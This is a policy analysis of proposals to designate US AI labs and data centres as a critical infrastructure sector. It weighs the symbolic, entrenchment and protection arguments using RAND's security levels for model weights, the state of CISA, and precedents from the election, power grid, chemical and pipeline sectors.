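# Designating AI labs as critical infrastructure: symbolism, entrenchment or real protection

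## What critical infrastructure status is and where AI labs stand

Critical infrastructure is the official US term for systems whose loss would seriously harm the country, such as the power grid, the water supply and the banks. The federal government groups them into 16 sectors and makes an agency responsible for each. Some advocacy groups want the president to add a seventeenth for artificial intelligence, which would include OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Supporters argue that foreign governments have strong reasons to steal or sabotage these models, and that no company can defend itself against a state alone. Some critics think the label would be only symbolic. Others fear that it would help the leading labs keep their lead, mark them out as targets, or give the authorities a new tool to use against protesters.

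### The legal definition and the 16 sectors

The idea of critical infrastructure began in war planning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a survey written for members of Congress, British and American theorists between the world wars speculated that bombers could win a war with relatively few resources by hitting the industries an enemy depended on. During the Second World War, Allied planners persistently struggled to identify those industries. President Clinton applied the idea to home defence in a 1998 directive. Congress wrote the current definition in the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, shortly after the attacks of 11 September. The act's definition takes in both physical and virtual systems, and the test is whether the country would suffer debilitating harm to its security, economy, public health or safety if they broke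 down or were destroyed.

Congress defined critical infrastructure by the harm that would follow if it stopped working. To meet that definition, an advocate has to show that the country would suffer badly if AI labs' models went offline or malfunctioned. But a large part of the argument for protecting labs is about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a lab's most valuable possession. Whoever copies the weights has the model, but copying destroys nothing and takes nothing offline, so the harm from theft doesn't count toward meeting the definition. Once a sector exists, its agency may work on any risk to it, including theft.

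The definition is also loose. The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) national database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that almost anything can count as critical infrastructure under current policy. Showing that AI fits the definition therefore settles little, and the harder question is whether AI needs its own sector.

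Congress defined "critical infrastructure", but presidents list the sectors in directives to their own agencies. The current list comes from a directive President Obama issued in 2013 and has 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services and facilities, healthcare and public health, information technology, nuclear power, transportation, and water. In April 2024 President Biden replaced Obama's directive with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which kept the same 16 sectors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements*.

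Each sector has a lead agency, officially its "sector risk management agency", which works with the sector's companies to assess and reduce risk. For example, the Treasury leads for finance and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within DHS in 2018, leads for eight sectors, including information technology, and coordinates the system as a whole.

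Designating a sector as critical infrastructure does not by itself oblige anyone in it to do anything. The Congressional Research Service describes the arrangement as voluntary partnerships between government and industry, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls the lead agencies non-regulatory. A president can instruct agencies by memorandum, but an agency needs a statute before it can fine a private company for poor security. In NSM-22, the Biden administration conceded that voluntary measures had not achieved enough and that mandatory minimum requirements were necessary. *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation* (2024), from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the memorandum as a significant shift towards regulation, but it only announced an intention, and the powers had to come from elsewhere. Even the duty to report cyber incidents, which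 Congress imposed in a 2022 law known as CIRCIA, awaits its final rule. In May 2026, CISA (2026) was still arranging town hall meetings on the proposal.

### The four tests for a new sector

In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security to review the list of sectors and recommend additions. CISA answered that year with a framework for judging candidates. It consists of four tests:

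1. The candidate's assets, systems or networks belong together, because they perform common functions for the economy, government or society.
2. Disruption would do debilitating damage to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules, policies and governing bodies do not manage the sector's risks adequately.
4. The sector would gain something substantial from the coordination that designation brings.

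The tests help officials form a recommendation but do not bind the president. Their first candidates were space systems and the bioeconomy (the industries built on biotechnology), which CISA proposed to evaluate. Biden designated neither as a sector in NSM-22. Senior officials explained that space was already so embedded in "many different sectors" that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unusual enough to merit one.

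### The proposal for an AI sector

These refusals are the obvious precedent for AI. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, tries to show that AI qualifies where the rejected candidates did not. Its publisher, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy.

ARI defines the sector broadly, as every organisation, facility and technology whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. This includes model development (with the weights and the software used to evaluate models), data centres, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. It also includes some infrastructure from other sectors that was built for AI, such as the fibre that links AI data centres or a power plant on a data centre's campus. Labs, chip factories and cloud platforms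 are part of one chain of production, but most of the proposed sector's members already belong to the information technology, communications or critical manufacturing sectors. ARI leaves the exact membership open and wants CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to decide which systems count, by classifying them according to capability, use and potential for harm.

To show that disruption would be debilitating, Kelly and Maksimov mostly present evidence of adoption. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64 per cent of federal employees used AI applications several times a week or daily. The armed forces have used AI tools for targeting in Iran, and banks use them to detect fraud. A handful of companies build the models that everyone else's products run on, so a fault in one model could spread to all the products that use it. This is plausible, but ARI gives no example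 of it happening. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, but a syntax error stopped them from executing. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which shows that an enemy will attack computing facilities in wartime. Neither episode shows how much harm the United States would suffer if it lost a particular lab's models. Frequent use is weak evidence of that harm, since people also frequently use things they can easily replace.

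ARI's argument about the governance gap is stronger. Kelly and Maksimov argue that other agencies already regulated much of the space industry, whereas no authority oversees the AI sector's risks on a comparable scale. They add that AI has weaknesses other sectors don't: attackers can poison training data, steal weights, or "distil" a model by querying it repeatedly and training an imitation on the answers. Under the existing system, agencies consider AI chiefly as a hazard to other sectors. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has reviewed how lead agencies assess the risks of AI in the sectors they look after, but those assessments concern the hospital or utility using a model more than the security of the company that made it. The comparison with space is awkward for ARI, however, because officials refused to create a space sector on the grounds that space was spread across the other sectors,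 and ARI's main argument for an AI sector is that AI is spread across them too.

The case for better coordination is that companies can do only so much alone. Labs have good commercial reasons to guard their secrets, but ARI says that protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". A lab cannot collect foreign intelligence or guard the substation that feeds its data centre. It is less clear whether a lab needs a designated sector to receive help. ARI itself notes that in April 2026, without any designation, the White House science office told agencies to share information with companies about distillation campaigns.

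ARI divides its requests between the president and Congress. This division matters more than its report suggests, because the president could grant the designation in full and still leave the labs with no enforceable standard. ARI wants the president to issue a memorandum that names the sector, appoints a lead agency and brings the labs under CIRCIA's reporting duty. The lead agency would identify the sector's "systemically important entities", a category from NSM-22 for organisations whose failure would cause damage across the country, and would work with companies on security standards. Intelligence agencies would estimate the threats to AI and share what the law allows. The lead agency could also coordinate financing, faster permits and the use of the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industrial supply. ARI wants Congress to take the measures that require funding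 or legal force. Congress would direct CISA to form a task force that audits the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres and develops enforceable standards with the companies. It would also fund security research through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

### The government's position

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, does not regard AI itself as critical infrastructure. He told a conference in Maryland that AI is a capability "generated and derived from" infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He called the inputs on which AI runs, such as communications networks and data centres, "probably critical". On this view, a data centre may deserve federal protection, while the model running in it is a product, like spreadsheet software.

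ARI's account of how an adversary would attack gives this view some support. The priority targets it lists include the gas compressors that serve data centre hubs, large transformers, and the exchange points where internet traffic crosses between networks, most of which are already in the energy and communications sectors. Andersen's distinction works less well for theft. Guarding the power supply does not stop a spy from copying a model's weights, which are worth stealing because of what the model can do.

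Andersen also said that CISA is moving away from classifying whole industries and towards the "crown jewels", the particular systems whose failure would do the most harm. Adding any new sector would go against that policy.

Congress has so far focused on data centres rather than AI labs. On 29 April 2026 a House Homeland Security subcommittee heard testimony on whether AI data centres should become a critical infrastructure sector. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, complained in prepared remarks that the current framework "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for understanding the risk to data centres, coordinating with industry and leading the response to an attack. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63 per cent of the American market. Several security executives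 it interviewed favoured the designation but doubted it would be enough. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs described a Washington habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it." In written testimony to the subcommittee, Mark Montgomery (2026) said the administration had cut funding for key offices and closed channels for working with industry.

In June the American Security Project made a firmer version of the same request in *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). It called for AI data centres to become the seventeenth sector, under CISA, with federal baselines for cyber and physical security and more money and staff for the agency. Such a sector would consist largely of cloud companies. It would cover a lab that rents its computing power only through the lab's cloud provider, and would not cover the lab's offices, staff or internal networks.

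No decision on an AI sector had become public by early December 2026, and the framework such a sector would fit into is in doubt. In March 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14239 ordered a review of national preparedness policy, including NSM-22 (JD Supra, *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*). A year later, the policies due to follow from the order were still not available, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, does not include an AI sector or mention NSM-22, but it promises to simplify governance across the infrastructure sectors by "reducing redundant advisory bodies". CISA's strategic plan to 2030, released in October, mentions AI only briefly, according to Eric Geller's *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (2026).

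*The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post, points to a footnote in a GAO report suggesting that the NSM-22 memorandum is no longer publicly available. The evidence is thin, and removing a web page does not repeal a memorandum. But ARI's plan takes its systemically important entities and national risk plan from NSM-22, so a new AI sector would have much less to do if a successor memorandum left them out.

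### Labs as members of the information technology sector

AI labs already fall partly within the system. The information technology sector includes companies that make software and sell computing services, and a lab that sells access to a model over the internet does both. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, companies would place themselves in whichever sector best matches their business, and those above a certain size would have to report cyber incidents. A large lab could therefore have to report even without a separate AI sector.

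Former officials who have run the system tend to treat the choice between a new sector and an existing one as an administrative question. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at DHS, told CyberScoop for *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, either in their own sector or in existing ones such as information technology. Hayden noted that ANCHOR-CI, the system of councils DHS set up in July 2026, already lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. For a new sector, every department would have to agree on who leads it, and Hayden expects a turf war because Commerce and the Treasury have been prominent in the administration's AI policy. Maksimov prefers CISA as the lead because it already coordinates across departments. Bob Kolasky, a former director of CISA's National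 Risk Management Center, also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually be designated, but warned that the present 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning," which means that joining a sector does not guarantee any particular level of service.

### Three claims about cause and effect

The dispute, then, is over how much a separate AI sector would change for companies that arguably belong to a sector already. People who call designation symbolic claim it would change almost nothing. The president would sign a memorandum, an agency would gain a title and a council would meet, but the labs' defences would be no different. If that is right, industries that received the label without new money or a new statute should be no more secure than similar industries that never received it.

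According to the entrenchment argument, designation would change the market in favor of established labs. They would sit on the sector's council and help shape its standards. They could spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars in revenue, which a company trying to reach the frontier cannot do, and officials might regulate them more gently because of their new status. The argument fails if designation costs entrants little, or if established labs would have had the same access to government anyway.

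Of the three views, the expectation of real protection depends on the most conditions. Designation has to result in a lead agency with staff and money. That agency has to give labs intelligence they could not get otherwise, or set standards backed by a statute, an inspector and a penalty. The intelligence or standards then have to be good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. If any of these conditions fails, the designation is only symbolic, except that standards that bind labs without stopping the attacker may produce entrenchment without protection.

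The remaining objections depend on how other people would respond to the status. Attackers might choose targets because a government has called them critical, and police and prosecutors might treat a protest at a lab as an attack on infrastructure. Federal sentencing guidelines already provide for harsher punishment of computer crimes that seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. Judges apply the guidelines' own definition of the term, so the harsher punishment can apply even if no president has named the sector.

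## What a designation would deliver to a lab

If the president named an AI sector and made CISA its lead agency, within two years a lab could expect a responsible agency, a seat on a sector council, threat briefings, free security services, help after a breach and higher priority for federal attention. Most labs arguably belong to the information technology sector already, so designation should be credited only with what it adds to that, though supporters count all of these benefits as protection. The hardest test is whether the additions would help stop a state attacker from copying a model's weights.

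### Security levels and where labs stand

The usual yardstick comes from RAND (2024), a nonprofit policy research organisation. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from labs, government and the security industry, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. They then defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker a lab could probably hold off:

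1. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs.
2. SL2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular interest in the lab.
3. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
4. SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. The top nations can run more than 100 of these a year.
5. SL5 stops most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

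The cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. At SL4 a lab no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware to guard the most sensitive points. It uses purpose-built hardware to limit outgoing data and encrypts the weights even while a chip is using them. It also needs four independent layers of defence, because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else does. At SL5 it keeps the weights, apart from those serving customers, on a network with no outside connection. It needs eight independent layers of defence and protection equal to what the government requires for Top Secret intelligence. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The levels are rough. Some of the experts thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder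 the most capable states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of the requirements for the top security level, with contributions from security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI. The requirements are meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in enclaves, each inside a single building. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would keep a thief from sending a copy out even if the other defences failed. The buildings would follow the construction rules for rooms in which intelligence agencies handle secrets, and nobody would work alone in the most sensitive areas. Some of these requirements take years to meet. For example, chip makers have to design new security features into AI processors, and a lab that waits for a crisis will be too late to influence the design.

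Labs don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading labs broadly at SL3, which means they could probably stop criminals but not a determined state. Anthropic has at least one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and has made progress on another by limiting outgoing data, though in the network and not in the hardware. The essay also lists recent lapses at Anthropic, including one in April 2026 when unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, through a contractor's access. *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives a lower estimate, with most labs finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

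Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered state programmes only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", so the company was not promising to stop a state that had singled it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

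If these estimates are right, a designation has to move labs from about SL3 to SL4 or SL5 to protect their weights from states.

### A lead agency and a council

The president's memorandum would give labs a single agency to contact. Data centres already belong partly to the information technology sector and partly to communications, as Montgomery told Congress, and CISA is the lead agency for both. The American Security Project, which goes further than Representative Ogles, therefore isn't quite right, formally, that no federal agency is currently responsible for data centres. A separate sector could add an office whose staff know how labs work and how model weights differ from other trade secrets.

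CISA's record in communications suggests that a lead agency may do little by itself. GAO found in 2021 that CISA had not assessed whether its programmes for that sector were effective. By April 2026, according to Montgomery, it still hadn't, and the latest public plan for the sector dated from 2015. Meanwhile Salt Typhoon, a hacking group operated by China's Ministry of State Security, broke into at least nine American telephone and internet companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and stole recordings of senior officials' calls. These companies had the designation, a lead agency and a council, and they faced the kind of attacker that would target a lab.

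Salt Typhoon shows that designation alone isn't enough to keep states out, though nobody can say how the same companies would have fared without it. RAND drew the same inference from US intelligence assessments that several foreign agencies can penetrate US critical infrastructure. It concluded that the resources and requirements that come with the status do not reliably keep states out.

The council would bring together the security chiefs of competing labs and the officials who deal with them. The government has only recently rebuilt the system that such a council would join. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in private, because it exempted their meetings from the law that opens federal advisory committees to the public. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished it in March 2025. Companies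 cancelled meetings, and the oil and gas industry stopped sharing the findings of its cyber working group with the government. DHS unveiled the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on 1 July 2026, more than 15 months after CIPAC was abolished.

According to Smart Cities Dive, ANCHOR-CI has councils for single sectors, links between sectors, industries that span several sectors, and regions. DHS set it up for two years, with the option of renewal. Under CIPAC each industry chose its own representatives, but CISA's director now has the final say over members. That may make the councils quicker to convene, but it also makes a seat depend on the director's goodwill.

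Industry's main complaint is about legal risk. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections. These gave executives confidence to discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure, according to *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, a summary from Health-ISAC, the health industry's information sharing centre. By contrast, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) describes the new system as keeping CIPAC's legal protections. The two accounts may refer to different protections, since the foundation's brief describes the old protection as an exemption from open-meeting rules. If the industry's reading is correct, labs have particular reason to worry, because they compete directly with one another and a lab's lawyers are unlikely to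 let it describe a breach to rivals and officials without some protection.

A lab could sit on a council even if AI were not its own sector. CISA's director could seat it on the information technology sector's council, and ANCHOR-CI's councils for industries that span several sectors would suit AI well. The advantage of a dedicated council is that most members would have model weights to protect. They could share warnings and good practices through it, but each lab would still have to pay for and build its own defences.

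### Intelligence and clearances

Government intelligence is the strongest item on the list, because a lab cannot produce it for itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. A warning that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit a particular engineer, or exploiting a particular router, could stop a theft that no scan would have caught.

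Much of this can happen without a designation, and some of it already does. Anthropic briefed CISA and NIST on Mythos Preview when it released the model to selected companies, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary classified testing of new models, run jointly by CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency. The order also created a clearinghouse where developers and infrastructure operators work together on software flaws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). These channels mostly deal with what a model could do to others, and much less with the safety of the lab that built it. A designation could widen them to cover threats to the labs, but the president could also order that without designating a sector.

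Clearances matter because states try to place or recruit insiders. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points to deceptive remote hiring as well as recruitment, and argues that the commercial background checks most technology companies use are insufficient against such attackers. Montgomery described North Korean operatives who stole identities and got jobs as IT workers at Fortune 500 companies.

DHS has long sponsored clearances for selected people in the existing sectors. These let a security executive hear a classified briefing, but they don't vet the hundreds of researchers and engineers who might work with a model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting for such staff, from basic checks up to verified interviews with the employee and with references. They call this the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, and leave open whether it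 is good enough. To involve the government, they suggest classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal authority. A designation might help with information sharing, but it would not by itself give a lab the power to have its staff investigated.

### Free services and help after a breach

A designation gives organisations access to a range of services, often free, according to CyberScoop. They include cybersecurity software, incident response, help keeping operations running, access to a federal monitoring programme and tailored threat intelligence. CISA also scans organisations' internet-facing systems for known flaws. Information technology is already a designated sector, so a lab should qualify for most of this today.

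The scans would do little against a state. They find publicly known flaws, and RAND expects state attackers to have many that aren't public. Free guidance would also do little. RAND's first four levels each include a stage of CISA's published model for "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. Any company can download the model, but it still has to do the work of implementing it. In a later report on protecting labs' research insights, RAND noted that most frontier developers might already follow the practices that the lower levels require.

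The services have some value to a lab. In March 2026 Anthropic misconfigured its content management system and revealed information about Mythos Preview before it meant to, and later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. An outside assessment might have caught mistakes like these. Free help would matter more to the labs' smaller suppliers, such as a data centre operator with a small security team, since an attacker can reach a lab through a supplier.

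But the services cannot close the gap between SL3 and the top levels. CISA cannot turn an ordinary office into a secure facility, add tamper protection to a chip, or persuade a lab to cut the number of people with access to the weights, which some of RAND's experts wanted in the low tens. These measures require capital, new hardware and a willingness to slow down research. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national sprint towards SL5, a far larger undertaking than any service CISA offers.

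Incident responders can help a company restart a pipeline that an attacker has shut down, but they cannot retrieve a copied model. Once somebody notices the intrusion, they can find out how the thief got in, remove intruders who are still collecting data, and warn other labs. According to RAND, however, most advanced intruders remain inside a network for years before discovery. A lab can already call CISA, the FBI or a private firm. It might also have learned from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts that investigated major attacks, but the administration disbanded the board during its inquiry into Salt Typhoon.

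### A place in federal priorities

The best counterargument is that the government doesn't have enough people or intelligence to help everyone, and the label helps decide who gets them. CyberScoop reports that critical infrastructure status matters in how agencies divide limited resources. Under NSM-22, the list of systemically important entities is meant to guide federal activity, including sharing information and providing operational help. If a foreign intelligence service attacked a designated lab, a bank and a retailer in the same week, the retailer would probably have to wait for help.

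The status can also matter outside the federal government. In March 2020 CISA published advisory guidelines on which critical infrastructure workers states might exempt from pandemic closures. According to the Congressional Research Service, some states wrote the guidelines into their own rules. Companies in those states then had a legal reason to care whether the guidelines covered their workers.

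This argument supports giving labs priority more than giving them their own sector. Officials could put a lab on the NSM-22 list as an information technology company, since the list isn't limited to new sectors. A separate sector would help if its lead agency argued for labs that might otherwise lose out to large software and cloud companies.

The government's record with lists is also poor. The national asset database included petting zoos and, more seriously, the DHS inspector general found no assurance that it contained the assets that were critical. The department also had not standardised how states reported assets. For example, San Francisco listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations individually. Congress responded in 2007 by requiring the later, stricter list, which was classified. Yet CISA and others who worked with it told GAO that it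 was "of little use", and some states had stopped contributing to it.

An AI list could avoid these faults, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The broad sector that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes is the danger, because the more of its members officials put on the list, the less a listing would mean for a lab.

### CISA's capacity

The strongest evidence for calling the label symbolic is the condition of CISA, the agency that would have to deliver on it. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 CISA employees, about a third of the workforce, have left since President Trump returned to office. CISA put the vacancy rate in key mission areas at 40 per cent, according to Montgomery. He also cited press reports that the Stakeholder Engagement Division, which handled relations with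 industry, had lost as much as 95 per cent of its staff. A new sector would depend on that kind of work.

The administration's proposed budget for the 2027 fiscal year would go further, cutting as much as $707 million and up to 766 jobs from CISA, about a quarter of the remaining staff, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. Congress decides the final figure. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and did not receive early access to Mythos Preview when other agencies did. An industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom to share threat intelligence with at the agency. Even before the cuts, some experts doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure, so refilling the posts might not be enough.

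CISA shows signs of recovery. Early in 2026 Andersen, the acting director, announced plans for more than 300 new hires, which would replace about a third of those who had left. By September roughly 250 candidates were awaiting clearance, and Andersen was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency was also setting up ANCHOR-CI and finishing the incident-reporting rule (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). In October it began a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

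CISA's new hires would fill gaps in the existing 16 sectors. Unless Congress added money for a seventeenth, CISA would have to move staff to the labs from its work with water systems, hospitals and telephone companies. Those organisations gain more from basic help than a lab does.

### The election infrastructure precedent

Election offices went through almost the whole sequence that an AI sector would follow, from being designated to receiving services and then losing them. After Russian hackers probed state election systems in 2016, Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested designating election systems as critical infrastructure. Many state officials objected, because the states run elections and they feared a federal takeover. Johnson went ahead on 6 January 2017. He made elections a subsector of government facilities, which required neither a seventeenth sector nor a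 presidential memorandum. The National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members are the chief election officials in most states, passed a resolution against the designation the following month, but Johnson's successor kept it.

Federal help to election officials began before the designation. By election day in 2016, according to Johnson's later testimony, 33 states and 36 cities and counties had used the department's scanning tools or asked for its advice. The designation gave this work a permanent structure. Federal, state and local officials formed a council in 2017, and an information sharing centre for elections opened in 2018 under the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that already ran a similar centre for state governments. The elections centre grew to more than 3,000 members, including all 50 states. By 2020 every state also had network sensors, known as Albert, that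 check traffic for signs of known attacks. CISA later hired ten regional advisers to work with election officials.

The largest sums came from a grant programme that dated from 2002 and did not depend on the designation. Through it, Congress gave the states $380 million for election security in 2018 and $425 million more at the end of 2019. By comparison, the federal funding CISA cut for the nonprofit's work in March 2025 was about $10 million a year.

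The evidence on results consists mostly of opinion. In a 2020 GAO report, election officials from seven of the eight states interviewed said they were very satisfied with CISA's support. The council's leaders called that year's election the most secure in American history, but they were judging their own work. Nobody has shown how many intrusions the sensors or the centre prevented. Election offices also have more to gain from free monitoring than a leading lab does, because many are small county departments that have no security staff and could not buy the monitoring themselves, while a leading lab has the staff and the money.

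President Trump resented the claim about the 2020 election, and a source familiar with his thinking told Axios that he still associates CISA with it. In February 2025 the agency put staff who worked on elections on leave, began a review and ended its funding for the elections centre, which closed. The nonprofit's centre for state governments lost its federal money that September and began charging for membership. Election infrastructure kept its designation throughout, because officials could stop the services without revoking it. The elections centre depended on an agreement with CISA and on yearly appropriations, and no statute required the agency to continue. States kept the equipment they had bought with the grants.

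A lab that relied on federal briefings and monitoring could lose them in the same way, and labs sometimes have disputes with administrations. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found this to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

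## How a label becomes an enforceable rule, or fails to

Election offices kept their designation but lost the services that came with it, because no statute required CISA to provide them. Supporters of an AI sector can accept this and still argue that the label is a first step toward binding security rules, because Congress is more likely to regulate an industry that a president has already called critical. Americans for Responsible Innovation plans to seek the designation first and a statute afterward. Several American industries that presidents labelled critical decades ago later came under binding rules, and their histories show how much the label contributed.

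### From memorandum to penalty

Seven things have to be in place before a security rule binds a company. A presidential memorandum can supply some of them.

| Link | Can a president supply it alone? |
|---|---|
| Label | Yes |
| Lead agency | Yes, but not new staff |
| Statutory power over companies | No, though an older statute may already grant it |
| Written standard | Only a voluntary one, unless the agency has statutory power |
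| Inspection | Only with the company's consent, unless the agency has statutory power |
| Penalty | No |
| Money | Only by moving funds that Congress has already approved, within limits |

Most of the other steps from label to enforceable rule depend on statutory power. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, even during a war, without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The government likewise needs legal authority to fine a lab for poor security. Where it lacks that power, the Congressional Research Service notes, progress often depends on whether private owners are willing to pay for improvements and to report breaches that could damage their reputation or bring regulatory trouble.

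A president may be able to act without a new law by having an agency use broad powers that Congress gave it years ago for a new purpose. This worked for pipelines but failed for water systems. No such powers existed for the power grid or the chemical industry, so rules for both had to wait for Congress.

### The power grid and chemical plants

President Clinton's 1998 directive named electric power as critical infrastructure and made the Department of Energy the lead agency for it. The industry's reliability rules stayed voluntary for another seven years. On 14 August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators from both countries found that companies had broken the voluntary rules, and their first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

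Under the act, an industry-run body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts the standards and audits companies, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards or sends them back. Fines can reach $1 million a day for each violation. Charges on electricity users pay for NERC, so it doesn't depend on Congress for a yearly budget. The act's definition of a reliability standard includes cybersecurity, and in January 2008 the commission approved the first mandatory cyber standards, which remain in force. In 2019 NERC fined one power company $10 million for 127 violations.

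The blackout was an accident, though a software fault made it worse. Congress wanted to fix reliability, and the act it passed also covered cybersecurity. The act leaves out local distribution networks, so many small utilities fall outside the cyber standards.

Chemical plants got enforceable rules sooner, although they were labelled later. President George W. Bush's directive of December 2003 listed chemicals as a sector under the Department of Homeland Security, which had no power over the plants. Congress granted that power in October 2006, in a clause of a spending act, and the department issued its rules in April 2007. The rules responded to officials' fear after 11 September 2001 that terrorists would steal dangerous chemicals or blow them up where they were stored, rather than to a chemical disaster.

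The programme had standards, inspectors and fines, and the department could order a plant to stop operating. But an internal memo showed in late 2011 that, more than four years after the rules took effect, the department had not approved a single plant's security plan.

Congress had also given the programme an expiry date, which it kept extending. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky then blocked an attempt to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. CISA, which ran the programme by then, could no longer inspect the roughly 3,200 high-risk plants or make them screen their staff for links to terrorism. Chemicals are still one of the 16 sectors, and CISA is still their lead agency.

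The grid rules have outlived the chemical rules because NERC's authority has no expiry date and its money doesn't come from Congress, neither of which has anything to do with the label. A security statute for AI labs would benefit from both features.

### Pipelines and water systems

Clinton's directive also covered pipelines. In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and allowed its head to issue urgent security directives without the usual public consultation. For almost 20 years TSA did not use this power to protect pipeline companies' computers. It published voluntary guidelines instead, and GAO found in 2018 that the staff of its pipeline security branch had ranged from 1 to 14 people since 2010.

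On 7 May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, to shut its pipeline for several days. On 27 May TSA announced its first binding cyber directive for pipelines, which required operators to name a cybersecurity coordinator and report incidents to CISA within 12 hours. A second directive, in July, required specific defences. Companies complained that the defences suited office networks better than the machinery that runs a pipeline, and in 2022 TSA rewrote the directive to set goals and let operators choose how to meet them. Each directive expires after a year unless TSA renews it. In November 2024 the agency proposed a permanent rule.

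Pipelines had been designated critical infrastructure for 23 years before TSA issued their first binding cybersecurity rule, 20 days after a disaster. TSA could act that quickly only because Congress had given it the power two decades earlier.

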